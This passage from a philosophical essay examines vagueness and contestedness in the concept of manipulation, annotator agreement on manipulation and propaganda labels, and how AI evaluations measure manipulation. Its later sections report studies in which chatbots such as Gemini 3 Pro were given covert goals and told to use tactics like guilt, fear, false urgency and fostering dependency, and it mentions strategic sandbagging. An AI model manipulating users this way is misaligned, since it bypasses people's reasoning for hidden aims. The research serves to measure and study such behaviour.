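The degree theorist has to explain where these numbers come from, and why the right value is 0.60 rather than 0.61. On the usual rules, it is also half true that message 100 both is and is not manipulative, which sounds simply false. Some messages may also have no ranking relative to each other. We may be unable to say whether "manipulative" is truer of one horrifying picture or of forty dull reminders, just as we sometimes can't say which of two reddish patches is redder when they differ in both hue and brightness.

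Degrees of truth are also different from degrees of manipulativeness. It may be completely true that messages 160 and 200 are both manipulative, even though message 200 is more so.

We can answer the sceptic without choosing between these theories, since all of them allow message 1 to be innocent and message 200 to be manipulative. They differ about what the customer should think of message 90. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on vagueness recommends agnosticism about borderline cases, because someone who admits that a case is borderline admits that she doesn't know the answer. Crispin Wright and Stewart Shapiro think competent speakers can classify a borderline case either way without making a mistake. On either view, the customer can still complain that the company frightened her more than the risk justified.

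### The mountain comparison

Jongepier and Klenk make a similar point with a comparison to mountains, which they borrow from Chappell. In the passage they adapt, minor disputes about the borders of a concept do not threaten its "central territory". Everest is still a mountain even if nobody can say whether some hill in Wales is one.

The comparison is a good answer to the sorites argument, but it makes the grey area sound less important than it may be. A geologist can study a Welsh hill without deciding whether it is a mountain, but if a law fined companies for manipulating their customers, a court's classification of message 90 could decide whether the smoke alarm company was fined. The comparison also works only if people agree about the central cases. People agree that Everest is a mountain, but they argue about whether ordinary advertising is manipulation.

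### When people disagree about what counts

A sceptic can therefore make a stronger argument that doesn't depend on vagueness. People who argue about message 90 agree that fear and repetition make a message more manipulative, but in other disputes people disagree about which features matter at all.

One of Cohen's examples shows the difference. Michael thinks Rachel should stop looking for a job and take a master's degree until the market improves. His advice is excellent, he has no ulterior motive, and he plans to do the same himself. But Rachel compulsively does the opposite of whatever he does, so he gives his advice in a flat voice to keep her from guessing his plans. Cohen thinks Michael acts manipulatively. Someone who defines manipulation as making a person's decision worse would disagree, because Michael has helped Rachel avoid an irrational choice. His advice is clearly manipulation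 if hiding something to steer a person is enough, and clearly not if the influence has to damage her reasoning, so neither side need think the case is borderline.

This dispute also differs from combinatorial vagueness, where people may agree on the relevant features but cannot say which combinations are enough for the term to apply. Here the two sides disagree about whether concealment matters in itself or only when it does damage.

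Such disagreements can affect large and familiar areas of life. Cohen says that lawyers manipulate witnesses and jurors and could hardly do their job well otherwise, but many lawyers would say that they are persuading them. If the two sides have different standards, studying more borderline jury speeches will not settle the matter. Still, the sceptic has not shown that every central case is in dispute. Few people would deny that Iago manipulated Othello, though philosophers disagree about which feature of his conduct makes it manipulation.

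### Essentially contested concepts

In *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), W. B. Gallie used the term for concepts whose proper use inevitably involves endless disputes about their proper use. He imagined a championship in a game like skittles, with no points and no judges. One team bowls for speed and another for direction. Each team's supporters call it "the champions" because they think it plays the game best, and they try to win over everyone else. Keeping score would not settle the dispute, because they disagree about what counts as playing well.

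Democracy was one of Gallie's real examples. Some people think it is mainly the power of a majority to choose and remove governments. Others put more weight on every citizen's equal chance of holding office, or on continuous participation in political life. Gallie thought that "perfectly respectable arguments and evidence" could sustain such disputes even though no argument could end them. A person can therefore give good reasons for her conception of democracy even if she will never convince all her opponents.

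Manipulation has some of the features Gallie required. It is complex, people rank its elements differently, and new technologies keep producing forms of influence that nobody had in mind when they learned the word. People also use the word to attack others and defend themselves. But Gallie's first condition is that the concept must credit someone with a valued achievement. Calling a team champions or a government democratic does this, but calling someone a manipulator usually doesn't. We might get round this by treating fair influence as the contested achievement and manipulation as one way of failing at it. That seems reasonable, though it goes beyond what Gallie wrote.

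Gallie also wanted to distinguish contested concepts from confused ones, where people use one word for different things and only seem to disagree. He required rival users to accept the authority of a shared exemplar, such as the democratic tradition that includes the French Revolution. For manipulation, the exemplar might be Iago, as a model of what to avoid. If one person's model were Iago and another's were a sulking husband, and neither accepted the other's, the word might simply be ambiguous. Gallie's last condition was that continued competition between the uses should plausibly help sustain or develop the exemplar's achievement. Arguments about manipulation might do something similar by helping people notice unfair methods of influence, but they might only produce more accusations.

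We can partly test which kind of disagreement this is by comparing people's judgements across several cases. If people agree about the scale and differ only on where to draw the line, anyone who calls message 90 manipulative should also call message 120 manipulative. If one person condemns Michael but not message 200, and another does the reverse, no single scale with a movable line can represent both people's judgements.

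### Lines, bands and separate verdicts

Where people agree about a scale and only the cut-off is vague, they can stipulate a precise one. A regulator could allow companies three sales messages a week without claiming that the fourth is different in kind. We can judge such a limit by much the same standards that Carnap set for new concepts. A limit of three messages is simple, and it fits ordinary usage better than a limit of three hundred, which would allow some of the clearest cases of pestering.

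Traffic law has both precise limits and open standards. Drivers usually know whether they are obeying a speed limit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language*, the law also needs rules against careless driving, because people can drive badly in too many ways for one measurable test to cover. Someone driving on ice at 60 mph may be within the limit and still be driving dangerously. Similarly, a company could obey the limit of three messages a week and make all three terrifying. A rule against frightening customers more than the risk justifies would cover the pictures as well as the repetition, but companies would find it harder to know in advance exactly what the rule forbade.

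Montana shows what can go wrong with an open standard. Montana Code Annotated's *Speed restrictions* (1997) required drivers to go no faster than was "reasonable and proper" given conditions such as traffic, brakes and the road surface. A driver named Stanko had been doing 85 mph in a fairly new car, in daylight, on a dry and quiet rural road. In 1998 the Montana Supreme Court held that the rule did not clearly prohibit this, and voted 4–3 to strike the rule down as too vague. Truck News' *Montana looks for a quick solution on speed limits* reported the majority's view that drivers had no fair notice of what speed would be a violation. The state then adopted a limit of 75 mph on interstate highways.

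The close vote suggests that the case against open standards was not overwhelming. Waldron (2011), in *Vagueness and the Guidance of Action*, discusses a similar Ohio law about "reasonable speed" and argues that such standards guide people because drivers must work out what the circumstances require. This seems right for a company deciding how to write to its customers, but it is less reassuring for someone who faces a criminal penalty because a judge disagreed about what the circumstances required.

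Another option is to leave a band of cases undecided. A regulator could penalize messages from 150 upwards, leave those below 50 alone, and send advice about the rest. The edges of the band would be vague too, so the regulator would have to stipulate them. Courts have less freedom because they must decide the cases before them. Ronald Dworkin thought there was almost always a right answer for a judge to find, while H. L. A. Hart thought the law leaves judges a choice in some borderline cases. If Hart is right, a company could lose a case over message 90 even though it had no definite legal duty not to send it.

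Drawing a boundary, whether sharp or vague, doesn't settle which features make an influence manipulative. Anyone who stipulates that concealment is enough takes a side against those who think the influence must also do damage. A legislature may have good reasons to stipulate a definition for a particular purpose. In the English case *Garner v Burr*, the appeal court treated a chicken coop on iron wheels as a "vehicle" under a law requiring tyres, presumably to protect road surfaces. The same coop might not be a vehicle under a law that taxed vehicles. But a definition chosen for one law doesn't show that people who use the word differently elsewhere are mistaken.

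Without such a purpose, we can only judge Michael by each standard separately. He concealed something to steer Rachel, and he also left her better placed to choose well. Calling his advice a borderline case would misrepresent the dispute, because each side is sure of its answer.

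## How well people and language models agree on what is manipulative

Researchers who build systems to detect manipulation need labelled examples, so they ask people to read conversations and say whether each one is manipulative. These annotators usually have to answer yes or no, so they cannot report, as we did for Michael's advice to Rachel, that a conversation is manipulative by one standard but not by another. Several people normally label the same conversation, and how often they agree is some evidence of whether they share a concept of manipulation.

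### Correcting agreement for chance

Suppose Ana and Ben each read 100 dialogues and say whether each one is manipulative. They both answer yes to 40 and both answer no to 40. They disagree on the other 20, with Ana alone answering yes to ten and Ben alone answering yes to the other ten. They agree on 80% of the dialogues, but since each of them answers yes half the time, they would agree on about 50% by chance.

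Researchers correct for this with a statistic called kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

For Ana and Ben, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Now suppose they both answer yes to 85 dialogues, both answer no to five, and disagree on the other ten, with each answering yes to five of those. They agree on 90% of the dialogues, but each answers yes to 90 out of 100. Two people who answered yes that often without reading anything would both say yes 81% of the time and both say no 1% of the time. Chance agreement is 0.82, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found this pattern among language models that rate other models' answers. Because they gave nearly everything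 the same label, such as "safe", their raw agreement made them look much more consistent than they were.

Fleiss' kappa applies the same idea to three or more annotators. Krippendorff's alpha is similar, and on a rating scale it can count small disagreements as less serious than large ones. Researchers often describe values between 0.41 and 0.60 as "moderate", though this is only a convention.

### Film scripts, reality television and courtrooms

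In *MentalManip*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) collected dialogues from film scripts. They defined mental manipulation as using language to affect or control someone's psychological state or perception for the manipulator's benefit. Seventeen college students attended tutorials and read instructions, and three of them labelled each dialogue. Their agreement on whether a dialogue was manipulative was 0.596 (Fleiss' kappa).

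We can reconstruct the figure of 0.596 from the published counts. All three students agreed on 2,915 of the 4,000 dialogues, or 73%. Two students who had read the same dialogue agreed about 82% of the time. Since about two thirds of all answers were yes, chance would have produced 55% agreement, and correcting for this gives 0.596. The 4,000 dialogues remained after a quality review of 4,876, so the students may have agreed less often across all 4,876.

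The film dialogue is not a fair sample of ordinary conversation either, because Wang and colleagues selected it by searching scripts for phrases that websites attribute to manipulative people, such as "you are too sensitive", and by using a classifier to find more candidates. Their list of manipulation techniques includes "persuasion or seduction", which covers using logical reasoning to make others lower their defences. Anyone who contrasts manipulation with rational persuasion would object to counting logical reasoning as manipulation. Students who all followed the list could therefore agree perfectly and still be labelling something broader than manipulation.

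In *SELF-PERCEPT*, Khanna, Seth and colleagues (2025) asked five students to label 220 conversations from the reality show *Survivor*, each with at least three speakers. Their kappa was 0.429. This is not directly comparable to the higher figure for films, because the students chose among 12 labels, 11 of them for different tactics, and could give a conversation more than one.

On average, about three of the five students agreed when a conversation was not manipulative, but fewer than two agreed on feigning innocence, accusation or denial. The dataset used the most common label, so two votes out of five could be enough to assign a tactic. The students thought feigning innocence was fairly easy to identify and intimidation was hard, yet they agreed more often on intimidation. Perhaps each student felt sure about feigned innocence but saw it in different places from the others.

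*CLAIM* (Sheshanarayana, Magar and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of courtroom conversations taken from transcripts of American courts and staged television shows such as *The People's Court*. The four researchers labelled 1,063 conversations themselves, relying partly on inferences from language models. They later labelled 100 conversations independently to check their agreement. Kappa was 0.68 for whether a conversation was manipulative and 0.59 for who the main manipulator was, and alpha was 0.41 for which techniques the manipulator used. The researchers had designed the categories together, so they should agree on them better than strangers would, and they kept only conversations on which most of them agreed.

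In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), two trained annotators rated how manipulative a chatbot had been in 17 conversations, on a scale from 1 to 5. They gave the same score to only six, but their alpha was 0.61. Alpha counts near misses as partial agreement, so their other scores must often have been close. They seem to have agreed roughly on which conversations were more manipulative, though 17 is a very small sample.

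### Higher agreement without better labels

In *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to select reliable annotators by having applicants label 100 of the film dialogues on which Wang's students had been unanimous. Only the 12 applicants who matched at least 85% of the students' labels could continue.

A test like this should remove people who are careless or have misunderstood the task, but it also removes careful people who have a different standard. Suppose the first group of students tended to call any cruel remark manipulative. An applicant who distinguished cruelty from manipulation might fail, while those who passed would agree with each other partly because they shared the first group's mistake. Agreement would rise, but the labels would capture manipulation no better than before.

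The 12 annotators reached a kappa of only 0.52 on 5,000 dialogues from web videos. These dialogues were probably harder to judge than film dialogue because the videos were unscripted and their transcripts contain hesitations, interruptions and unfinished sentences, so the low agreement doesn't show that the test failed.

Another way to raise agreement is to show annotators a language model's suggestions. In *Hybrid Annotation for Propaganda Detection* (2025), three people labelled propaganda in tweets, and their alpha for broad categories was 0.21. In a second study, annotators first saw labels and passages suggested by a language model. Alpha rose to 0.61, and the average time per tweet fell from 152 seconds to 41. The suggestions may have helped annotators notice things they had missed, or annotators may simply have accepted them. Either would raise alpha. To find out which happened, we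 would need to see how annotators respond when some suggestions are deliberately wrong.

### Agreement about propaganda techniques

Researchers have studied propaganda in a similar way, often asking annotators to mark the exact words that use a technique. For the best-known corpus, Giovanni Da San Martino and colleagues identified 18 techniques in news articles in 2019, including name-calling. Researchers usually measure agreement on passages with gamma, a statistic that corrects for chance and gives partial credit when two marked passages overlap.

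*When Agents Persuade* (2026) reports that annotators' initial agreement (gamma) on that corpus was 0.30 to 0.34 for the marked passages, and 0.24 to 0.28 when they also had to name the same technique. Most of the disagreement was therefore over which passages to mark.

Some of this disagreement may come from how much text annotators mark and have little to do with the concept of propaganda. If one annotator marks "this shameful betrayal" and another marks only "betrayal", they have noticed the same thing but don't fully agree. *Reasoning for Propaganda Detection via Label-Guided CoT Optimisation* (2026), which covers 20 techniques, notes that small differences like this lower agreement. In *ConspirED* (2025), a study of conspiracy theories, agreement (gamma) was higher for passages with labels (0.57) than for passages alone (0.49). The annotators had found similar content, but one habitually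 marked longer passages.

People can agree very well when they judge whole articles. *When Agents Persuade* had annotators decide whether each of 200 articles was propaganda, and two of the annotators reached a kappa of 0.85. A long article provides many clues, and annotators don't have to decide where a passage begins.

*ProBel* (2026), which uses 23 techniques, reports a gamma of about 0.54 for passages in both Arabic and English. This score measures how well individual annotators matched the final labels, which experts had produced by reviewing those same annotations. Some agreement is therefore built in, so the score is not directly comparable with the figures for the 2019 corpus.

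*Fine-tuning with Hierarchical Prompting for Robust Propaganda Classification Across Annotation Schemas* (2026) found less agreement on propaganda tweets when the categories described what the propagandist was trying to do. Kappa was 0.309 with these new categories, compared with 0.594 for an existing set. The study attributes the disagreement to tweets that could plausibly serve several purposes, rather than to unclear guidelines. This result matters most for manipulation because many definitions of it also depend on the influencer's aims, which a short text often leaves open.

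Agreement is also low outside manipulation and propaganda. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) asked people to identify evaluative language. Their alpha was 0.38 on whether a text was evaluative, and no higher than 0.19 for "Judgement", the category for evaluations of people and their conduct. If people find it this hard to recognize when a writer is judging someone, it isn't surprising that they disagree when they have to judge for themselves whether a writer is being manipulative.

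### Language models against human labels

Gao and colleagues tested several language models without giving them examples. The next table shows how often three of the models matched the human labels. The second column is the share of test dialogues that people labelled manipulative, which is also the score a program would get by labelling every dialogue manipulative.

| Material | Always yes | GPT-5 Chat | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek-R1 |
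|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film dialogues | 69% | 73% | 75% | 74% |
| Web videos | 70% | 71% | 63% | 71% |
| Courtrooms | 61% | 65% | 63% | 62% |

None of the models did much better than a program that ignored the dialogue, and on the web videos Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse than it. All three models date from 2025, and their developers have since released more capable ones, but the errors are still informative because they follow a pattern.

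GPT-5 Chat flagged 96% of the film dialogues that people had called manipulative, but its precision and recall imply that it also flagged about 80% of those people had called innocent. Its agreement with the human labels, corrected for chance, was therefore only about 0.2. With courtroom conversations it made the opposite error, finding only 46% of those labelled manipulative, though nearly all the ones it flagged were manipulative by the researchers' standard.

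The film and video tests included only dialogues on which all three annotators had agreed, so these were clear cases for the annotators. The models seem to have applied a different threshold for manipulation than the annotators did, and the difference depended on the material. Perhaps tactics that look suspicious between friends look normal in a lawsuit, where everyone expects the parties to argue for their own side.

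Training on each dataset reduced the gap. After Gao and colleagues trained MiniCPM3-4B, a far smaller model than GPT-5 Chat, it matched 79% of the film labels, 80% of the video labels and 91% of the courtroom labels. It probably learned what four particular researchers counted as manipulative, rather than coming to understand courtrooms better in general than GPT-5 Chat does. High accuracy on one dataset is therefore weak evidence that a model can recognize manipulation elsewhere.

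Comparisons between models and people are sometimes unequal. Wang and colleagues trained their students, but only asked the models whether a dialogue contained elements of mental manipulation, without defining the term. GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, flagged 312 of 899 non-manipulative dialogues as manipulative. Some of these may have been mistakes by any standard, but others may have come from an understanding of the word that the students had been taught to set aside.

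Models that give scores have similar problems. For *CogManip* (2026), people and an AI judge scored 1,680 dialogues. Some people used a range from 0 to 120, while the judge's scores were mostly between 20 and 40. After the researchers rescaled each rater's scores to the same average and spread, the correlation between people and the judge was 0.459, which means that one set of scores accounts for about 21% of the variation in the other. The researchers cite a tiny p-value as strong evidence of consistency, but with so many dialogues, it shows only that the correlation is not zero.

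### Emotional speech

A model may also misclassify strong feelings as manipulation. In an example from Gao and colleagues, people had labelled a confused exchange about a visit as innocent, but a small model labelled it manipulative, citing guilt, emotional language and a sudden change of subject. A second model, trained with Gao and colleagues' method, gave the right label. But its explanation was partly that "stupid cow" could be playful banter, so it may not have interpreted the conversation much better.

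Similarly, Wang and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT and GPT-4 tended to call a dialogue manipulative if it contained profanity, even when nobody was trying to manipulate anyone.

Language models can make the opposite mistake about emotion when they are asked about lying instead of manipulation. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025) tested whether models could detect lies and found that they often took strong emotion as a sign of truthfulness. In one case, a speaker exaggerated his feelings to seem credible, and the model judged him truthful. So a model might call a grieving woman manipulative when asked about manipulation and honest when asked about lying. Both answers could come from a crude association between emotion and the word in the question.

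These examples show that the error occurs but not how often. A better test would use pairs of messages with the same emotional wording, in which one account is true and the other invented. The model would also need the facts, since nobody could tell the messages apart by their wording alone. If it flagged both messages as manipulative equally often, it would be responding to the emotion.

### Agreement between model judges

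Researchers who don't trust one model often compare the answers of several. In *CONSCIENTIA* (2026), three language models judged how AI agents had behaved in a simulated New York. The judges agreed fairly well on whether an agent had headed efficiently for its destination (alpha = 0.648), but much less on how susceptible it had been to manipulation. The researchers suggest that a subtle manipulation can look much like a harmless detour.

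*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree* found that individual judges were reasonably consistent with themselves but disagreed substantially with each other. Adding judges therefore doesn't guarantee a more reliable answer, because a vote among models with different standards produces another standard that nobody chose.

We should also compare an AI judge's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) measured whether language models gave up a position when a user challenged it. Two people reached a kappa of only 0.395 on whether a model had given in, and the AI judge's agreement with them was between 0.405 and 0.469. The judge agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other, although the comparison used only 30 items. Most disagreements concerned cases where a model partly gave in.

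In the study of evaluative language, the models matched a senior researcher's labels better than linguistics trainees did. This agreement would be useful for labelling thousands of texts as that researcher would, but it doesn't show that the researcher was right.

### Changing the definition in the prompt

In *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026) tested whether models apply the definitions written into their instructions. They had three models label the same texts under competing definitions of six disputed concepts, including protest, terrorism and hate speech. As a control, they also reworded some definitions without changing their meaning.

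Changing the definition of protest altered 40% to 47% of the labels on average, depending on the model, while rewording altered 6% to 12%. One text described about a dozen people outside a school who wanted a board member to resign. All three models labeled it a protest when the definition required three participants, and none did when it required 50. Across the six concepts, changing the definition always altered more labels than rewording did.

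For hate speech, a new definition changed only 3% to 5% of the labels, but few labels could change, because the models found hate speech in at most 3.3% of the texts under any definition. The small change therefore doesn't mean that the definitions were nearly equivalent.

Definitions of manipulation differ in ways that should matter just as much, although Mamaev and colleagues did not test manipulation. If a doctor showed a smoker horrifying pictures purely for the smoker's own good, Wang and colleagues' definition would probably not count this as manipulation, because the doctor gains nothing. Sunstein's definition could count it if the pictures left the smoker too little room for reflection. We would learn little from a report that a model labelled 30% of some messages manipulative unless we knew which definition it had used.

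If replacing words in the instructions with synonyms can change one label in ten, a small difference between two sets of messages might depend on how the instructions were worded.

### Mistakes, missing context and different standards

People who disagree about a dialogue may have been careless, lacked information, or applied different standards. We can't tell which from kappa. Suppose Ana and Ben again agree on 80 of 100 dialogues, but this time only Ana answers yes to each of the other 20. In total, Ana now answers yes to 60 dialogues and Ben to 40. Chance agreement is 0.48 and kappa is about 0.62, almost the same as before.

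The two patterns of disagreement probably have different explanations. If Ana agrees with Ben about every dialogue he calls manipulative, they may share a view of what makes a dialogue manipulative and differ only in how much of it they require. If each of them equally often calls a dialogue manipulative when the other doesn't, a stricter threshold for Ben can't explain the disagreements. Either at least one of them makes mistakes, or they care about different features.

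In Mamaev and colleagues' results, a stricter definition changed labels mostly in one direction. One group that counts protests had tightened its definition to exclude labour strikes. With the new definition, one of the models changed 264 labels from protest to not a protest, and only ten the other way. Researchers could look for the same one-sided pattern in disagreements between pairs of human annotators.

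Researchers could detect carelessness by giving people some of the same dialogues again a few weeks later. Someone who disagrees with her own earlier answers as often as with her colleagues' probably doesn't have a settled standard. Claude Sonnet 5 changed 5% of its labels when it repeated part of the protest task, compared with 47% when it received a different definition, so random variation explains few of the changes under the new definition. The film annotators may have been less consistent, since they reported that after long sessions they became oversensitive and saw manipulation everywhere.

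Some evidence suggests that annotators who disagree are not just guessing. Gao and colleagues asked their annotators how confident they were, then calculated the majority's share of the total confidence in each dialogue. If everyone had been equally confident, that share would have been 0.67 for a two-to-one split and would have averaged about 0.89 across the dataset. The actual average was 0.87, so the outvoted annotators were, if anything, slightly more confident than the majority. We would expect this if they were applying a different standard, though confident people can also be careless.

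Missing context is easier to identify. Some film annotators recognized scenes from films such as *The Talented Mr. Ripley*, so they knew more about the characters than their colleagues did. The *Survivor* annotators said anger was hard to judge from a transcript because people express so much of it in their voices. If annotators agreed more after hearing the recording, the dialogue would have been a relative borderline case, which more information can settle.

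Annotators could also be allowed to answer that they can't tell. Mamaev and colleagues gave their models this option, and for protests the models used it for 9% to 63% of the texts, depending on the model and the definition. A form that allows only yes or no makes all such cases look like judgements. When models lack the necessary facts, their answers can be arbitrary. Claude Sonnet 5 once labelled a batch of 50 news claims "indeterminate", then rejected all 50 when given the same instructions again.

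Different standards probably explain some of the disagreement about manipulation too. Wang and colleagues say that some of their students set a higher threshold than others. *CogManip* removed differences in how generously people scored and still found only moderate agreement between people and the AI judge, so thresholds cannot be the whole explanation. Political material might add the partisan effects we saw in the nudge studies.

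### What moderate agreement shows about the concept

The annotators agreed far too often for each to be using "manipulative" in their own way. Three students reading the same film dialogue gave the same answer nearly three times out of four. But some of this agreement came from training. The students had attended the same tutorials, and Gao and colleagues' annotators had passed a test based on other people's labels. We would learn more about the ordinary concept of manipulation from people who had been given no definition.

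People can disagree even when they apply a precise rule, so moderate agreement doesn't show that manipulation has no definition. Perfect agreement wouldn't show that the concept is purely descriptive either, because annotators might all disapprove of the same things.

The results give some support to the idea that manipulation comes in degrees. The two people who rated chatbot conversations rarely chose the same number, but their numbers were often close, as we would expect if they were judging something like height by eye. We can be less sure that everyone is using the same scale, because the film and video studies report too little about which annotators disagreed with each other and in what direction.

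The courtroom researchers agreed more on whether someone was manipulative than on how. A cluster theory would roughly predict this, since people could recognize an overall resemblance without agreeing on which features produced it. But the pattern is only weak evidence for that theory, because people also have more ways to disagree when a question has many possible answers.

Researchers could test this more directly by asking one group of people to rate each dialogue for pressure, concealment and other features, and another group to judge whether it was manipulative. If the cluster theory is right, the second group should disagree most about dialogues rated high on some features and low on others, whereas if manipulation is one quantity with a vague threshold, they should disagree most about dialogues in the middle of the scale.

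The split votes would be the most useful data for such a test, but datasets often reduce them to a single label. In the film dataset, one of the three students disagreed with the other two on 1,085 dialogues. The majority version labels 802 of these manipulative, the same label it gives the 2,016 dialogues that all three students called manipulative.

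## How AI evaluations turn the concept into a measurement

Turning a split vote into a single label requires choosing what to count as manipulation. Researchers make many more such choices when they test how manipulative an AI model is, and readers can seldom see them in the final score.

### From a word to a score

In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Hanna Wallach and colleagues (2025) argue that people who evaluate AI face a problem social scientists know well. Nobody can observe democracy or intelligence directly, so researchers have to decide what they mean by the word and then find something they can record. Wallach and colleagues separate four levels:

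- The background concept is everything people mean by a word, including meanings that conflict.
- The systematized concept is the explicit definition a researcher chooses.
- The instrument is the procedure that applies the definition, such as a questionnaire or a set of instructions for annotators.
- The measurements are the labels or scores that come out.

Suppose a shop wants to know how often its chatbot manipulates customers. It defines manipulation as hurrying people into a decision, has a language model flag every message that mentions a deadline, and gets a score of 12%. A critic who says that flattery is also manipulation objects to the shop's definition. Another critic might accept the definition but object to how the shop measures it, because a chatbot can hurry people without mentioning a deadline.

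Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is named after. The shop's measure has little construct validity because it misses other ways of hurrying people and flags honest reminders that a sale ends tonight. Its score may also be unrelated to whether customers felt rushed.

### An earlier map

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), Micah Carroll and colleagues identified four questions on which definitions of manipulation by AI differ: whether the system has an incentive to change people, whether it acts as if it intends to, whether the influence is covert, and whether it harms anyone.

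A video app trained to maximize viewing time can meet some criteria for manipulation but not others. It has an incentive to make its users easier to hook, and they may not notice that their tastes are changing. But it may have no plan to change them, and some may be happier with their new tastes. Carroll and colleagues suggested calling a system manipulative if it acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change someone intentionally and covertly. Their definition doesn't require harm, and the words "as if" avoid the question of whether a machine can intend anything.

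### Google DeepMind's study of harmful manipulation

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Google DeepMind's own model, Gemini 3 Pro, in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, the largest of the recent studies. They define manipulation as influencing someone's decision by deliberately "circumventing or depreciating their capacity to reason". Their definition builds on Seliem El-Sayed and colleagues (2024), who used "persuasion" for any attempt to change beliefs or behaviour and treated manipulation as one kind of persuasion. They also borrow Noggle's idea that manipulation induces a faulty mental state.

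Akbulut and colleagues use "manipulation" and "harmful manipulation" interchangeably. They hold that bypassing someone's reasoning always harms her in one respect, which they call process harm, even if she ends up no worse off. The word "harmful" in their paper's title therefore doesn't exclude any manipulation. A second kind of harm, outcome harm, occurs only if the influence succeeds and the change is bad for her.

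The researchers ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. A British participant in the policy experiment might rate her support for high-speed rail from 0 to 100 and then discuss it with Gemini for at least five exchanges. Gemini had a covert goal of moving her in one direction. The researchers told it to use manipulative tactics in the "explicit steering" version, and not to deceive her or make things up in the "non-explicit" version. A third group turned over cards with one-sided arguments instead of talking to Gemini.

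Afterwards, participants gave a new rating and could act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus payment. The charities, funds and supplements were all invented, and the researchers told participants this at the end.

To measure how often Gemini manipulated people, a language model looked for eight cues in its replies about public policy:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
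- "othering and maligning", such as unfairly blaming a group
- raising doubts about the people and institutions around the user
- raising doubts about the user's own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity.

At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies with explicit steering and in 8.8% without it.

The researchers measured how far people's views moved by counting those who started on the opposite side from the chatbot or cards and crossed the midpoint of the scale. The percentages below come from their published counts.

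| Topic | Cards only | Chatbot, non-explicit | Chatbot, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

On public policy, explicit steering more than tripled the rate of cues, but the difference in how many people changed sides was not statistically significant. Dialogues with appeals to fear or guilt were, if anything, less likely to change minds, while those that maligned a group or cast doubt on the user's surroundings were more likely to. These correlations don't establish causation. Appeals to guilt may put people off, or Gemini may have used them when someone was already resisting.

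### What the study's numbers capture

Akbulut and colleagues call their measure of changed beliefs "persuasive efficacy", because a participant may have changed her mind for good reasons. We can't tell from the comparison with cards whether she did, because even an honest conversation might be more convincing than cards. The researchers suggest that talking to the model helped people engage with the technical details of the investments. A fourth group, talking to a chatbot that openly argued for one side using only good evidence, would have helped to separate manipulation from argument.

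The cut-offs matter too. Someone who moves from 49 to 51 has changed sides, while someone who moves from 5 to 45 hasn't.

Comparisons between topics depend heavily on the cards. The researchers also counted people who already leaned the model's way and moved at least halfway from their first rating to the end of the scale. Compared with the cards, explicit steering multiplied the odds of this shift by 4.76 in finance but only by 1.04 in health, even though the share who moved this far after talking to the steered chatbot was higher in health (59%) than in finance (49%). The ratios differ because 58% of people moved this far with the cards alone in health, compared with 17% in finance. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that more effective cards could partly explain the differences between topics.

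The cues fit the definition only loosely. An appeal to fear has to exaggerate or invent a danger, so an accurate warning doesn't count. But an appeal to guilt is any attempt to make someone feel that she has acted badly, whether or not she has. A reply that truthfully told a participant her favoured policy would hurt disabled people might be flagged even if it improved her reasoning. A reply that left out every fact on the other side might contain none of the cues. Manipulation is defined by the damage it does to reasoning, but the instrument treats it as a disjunctive concept, since any one of eight tactics is enough.

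Finding the cues was also difficult. The AI judge correctly classified 95% of clear examples but only 57% of a set chosen to include hard ones. On a small sample of these, experts agreed with the judge only slightly more often than chance would predict, and with laypeople no more often than chance.

Participants in India also responded differently from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. Akbulut and colleagues add that they studied only text, caused no real harm, and did not examine companionship or influence on whole groups.

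### Fifteen strategies in one total

*CogManip* defines manipulation similarly, as covert, strategic influence that interferes with deliberation to reach a predefined goal, but measures it very differently. A judge scores each conversation from 0 to 10 on each of 15 strategies, including fabrication, flattery, false urgency and emotional blackmail, for a total out of 150. Four of the 13 models tested averaged more than 30.

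The set-up probably raises these totals. Each model receives a hidden target and a description of the user's weaknesses. The judge, a version of GPT-4o, reads the model's private reasoning as well as its replies. It is told to find as many strategies as possible and not to "give 0 lightly", and it may count one sentence under several strategies. Adding up the scores also favours variety over severity. A conversation with faint traces of ten strategies, each scored 2, gets 20 points, twice as many as a conversation with a single case of emotional blackmail at the maximum score.

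The scores for some strategies may not measure manipulation. When the researchers told DeepSeek-V3.2 to be objective and respect the user's autonomy, its average scores fell by 1.03 for emotional blackmail and 1.41 for encouraging dependency, but rose for obfuscation and "strategic sandbagging", which includes feigning uncertainty or neutrality. The researchers suggest that these increases may reflect cautious wording rather than harmful manipulation.

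They also report that users resisted less when the total was higher, with a correlation of −0.89. GPT-4o played the users, with instructions that gave it a 30% to 60% chance of wavering whenever the model hit a weakness, so the correlation is weaker evidence of validity than it would be with human users. The same judge also scored both the manipulation and the resistance.

### Separating identification from evaluation

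*The Hidden Puppet Master* introduces PUPPET, a taxonomy for determining first whether an influence is manipulation and only then whether it is wrong. The first step covers how hidden the influence is, whether it exploits vulnerabilities, and whether it is tailored to the user. The second covers whom the influence benefits, how vulnerable the user is, and whether she can reverse what she does.

In the experiment, 1,035 people asked a chatbot for everyday advice. Some of the chatbots had a harmful hidden aim, such as making a lonely user dependent on AI, while others had one meant to be good for people. The researchers count both conditions as manipulative, so they reject the view that manipulation is wrong by definition.

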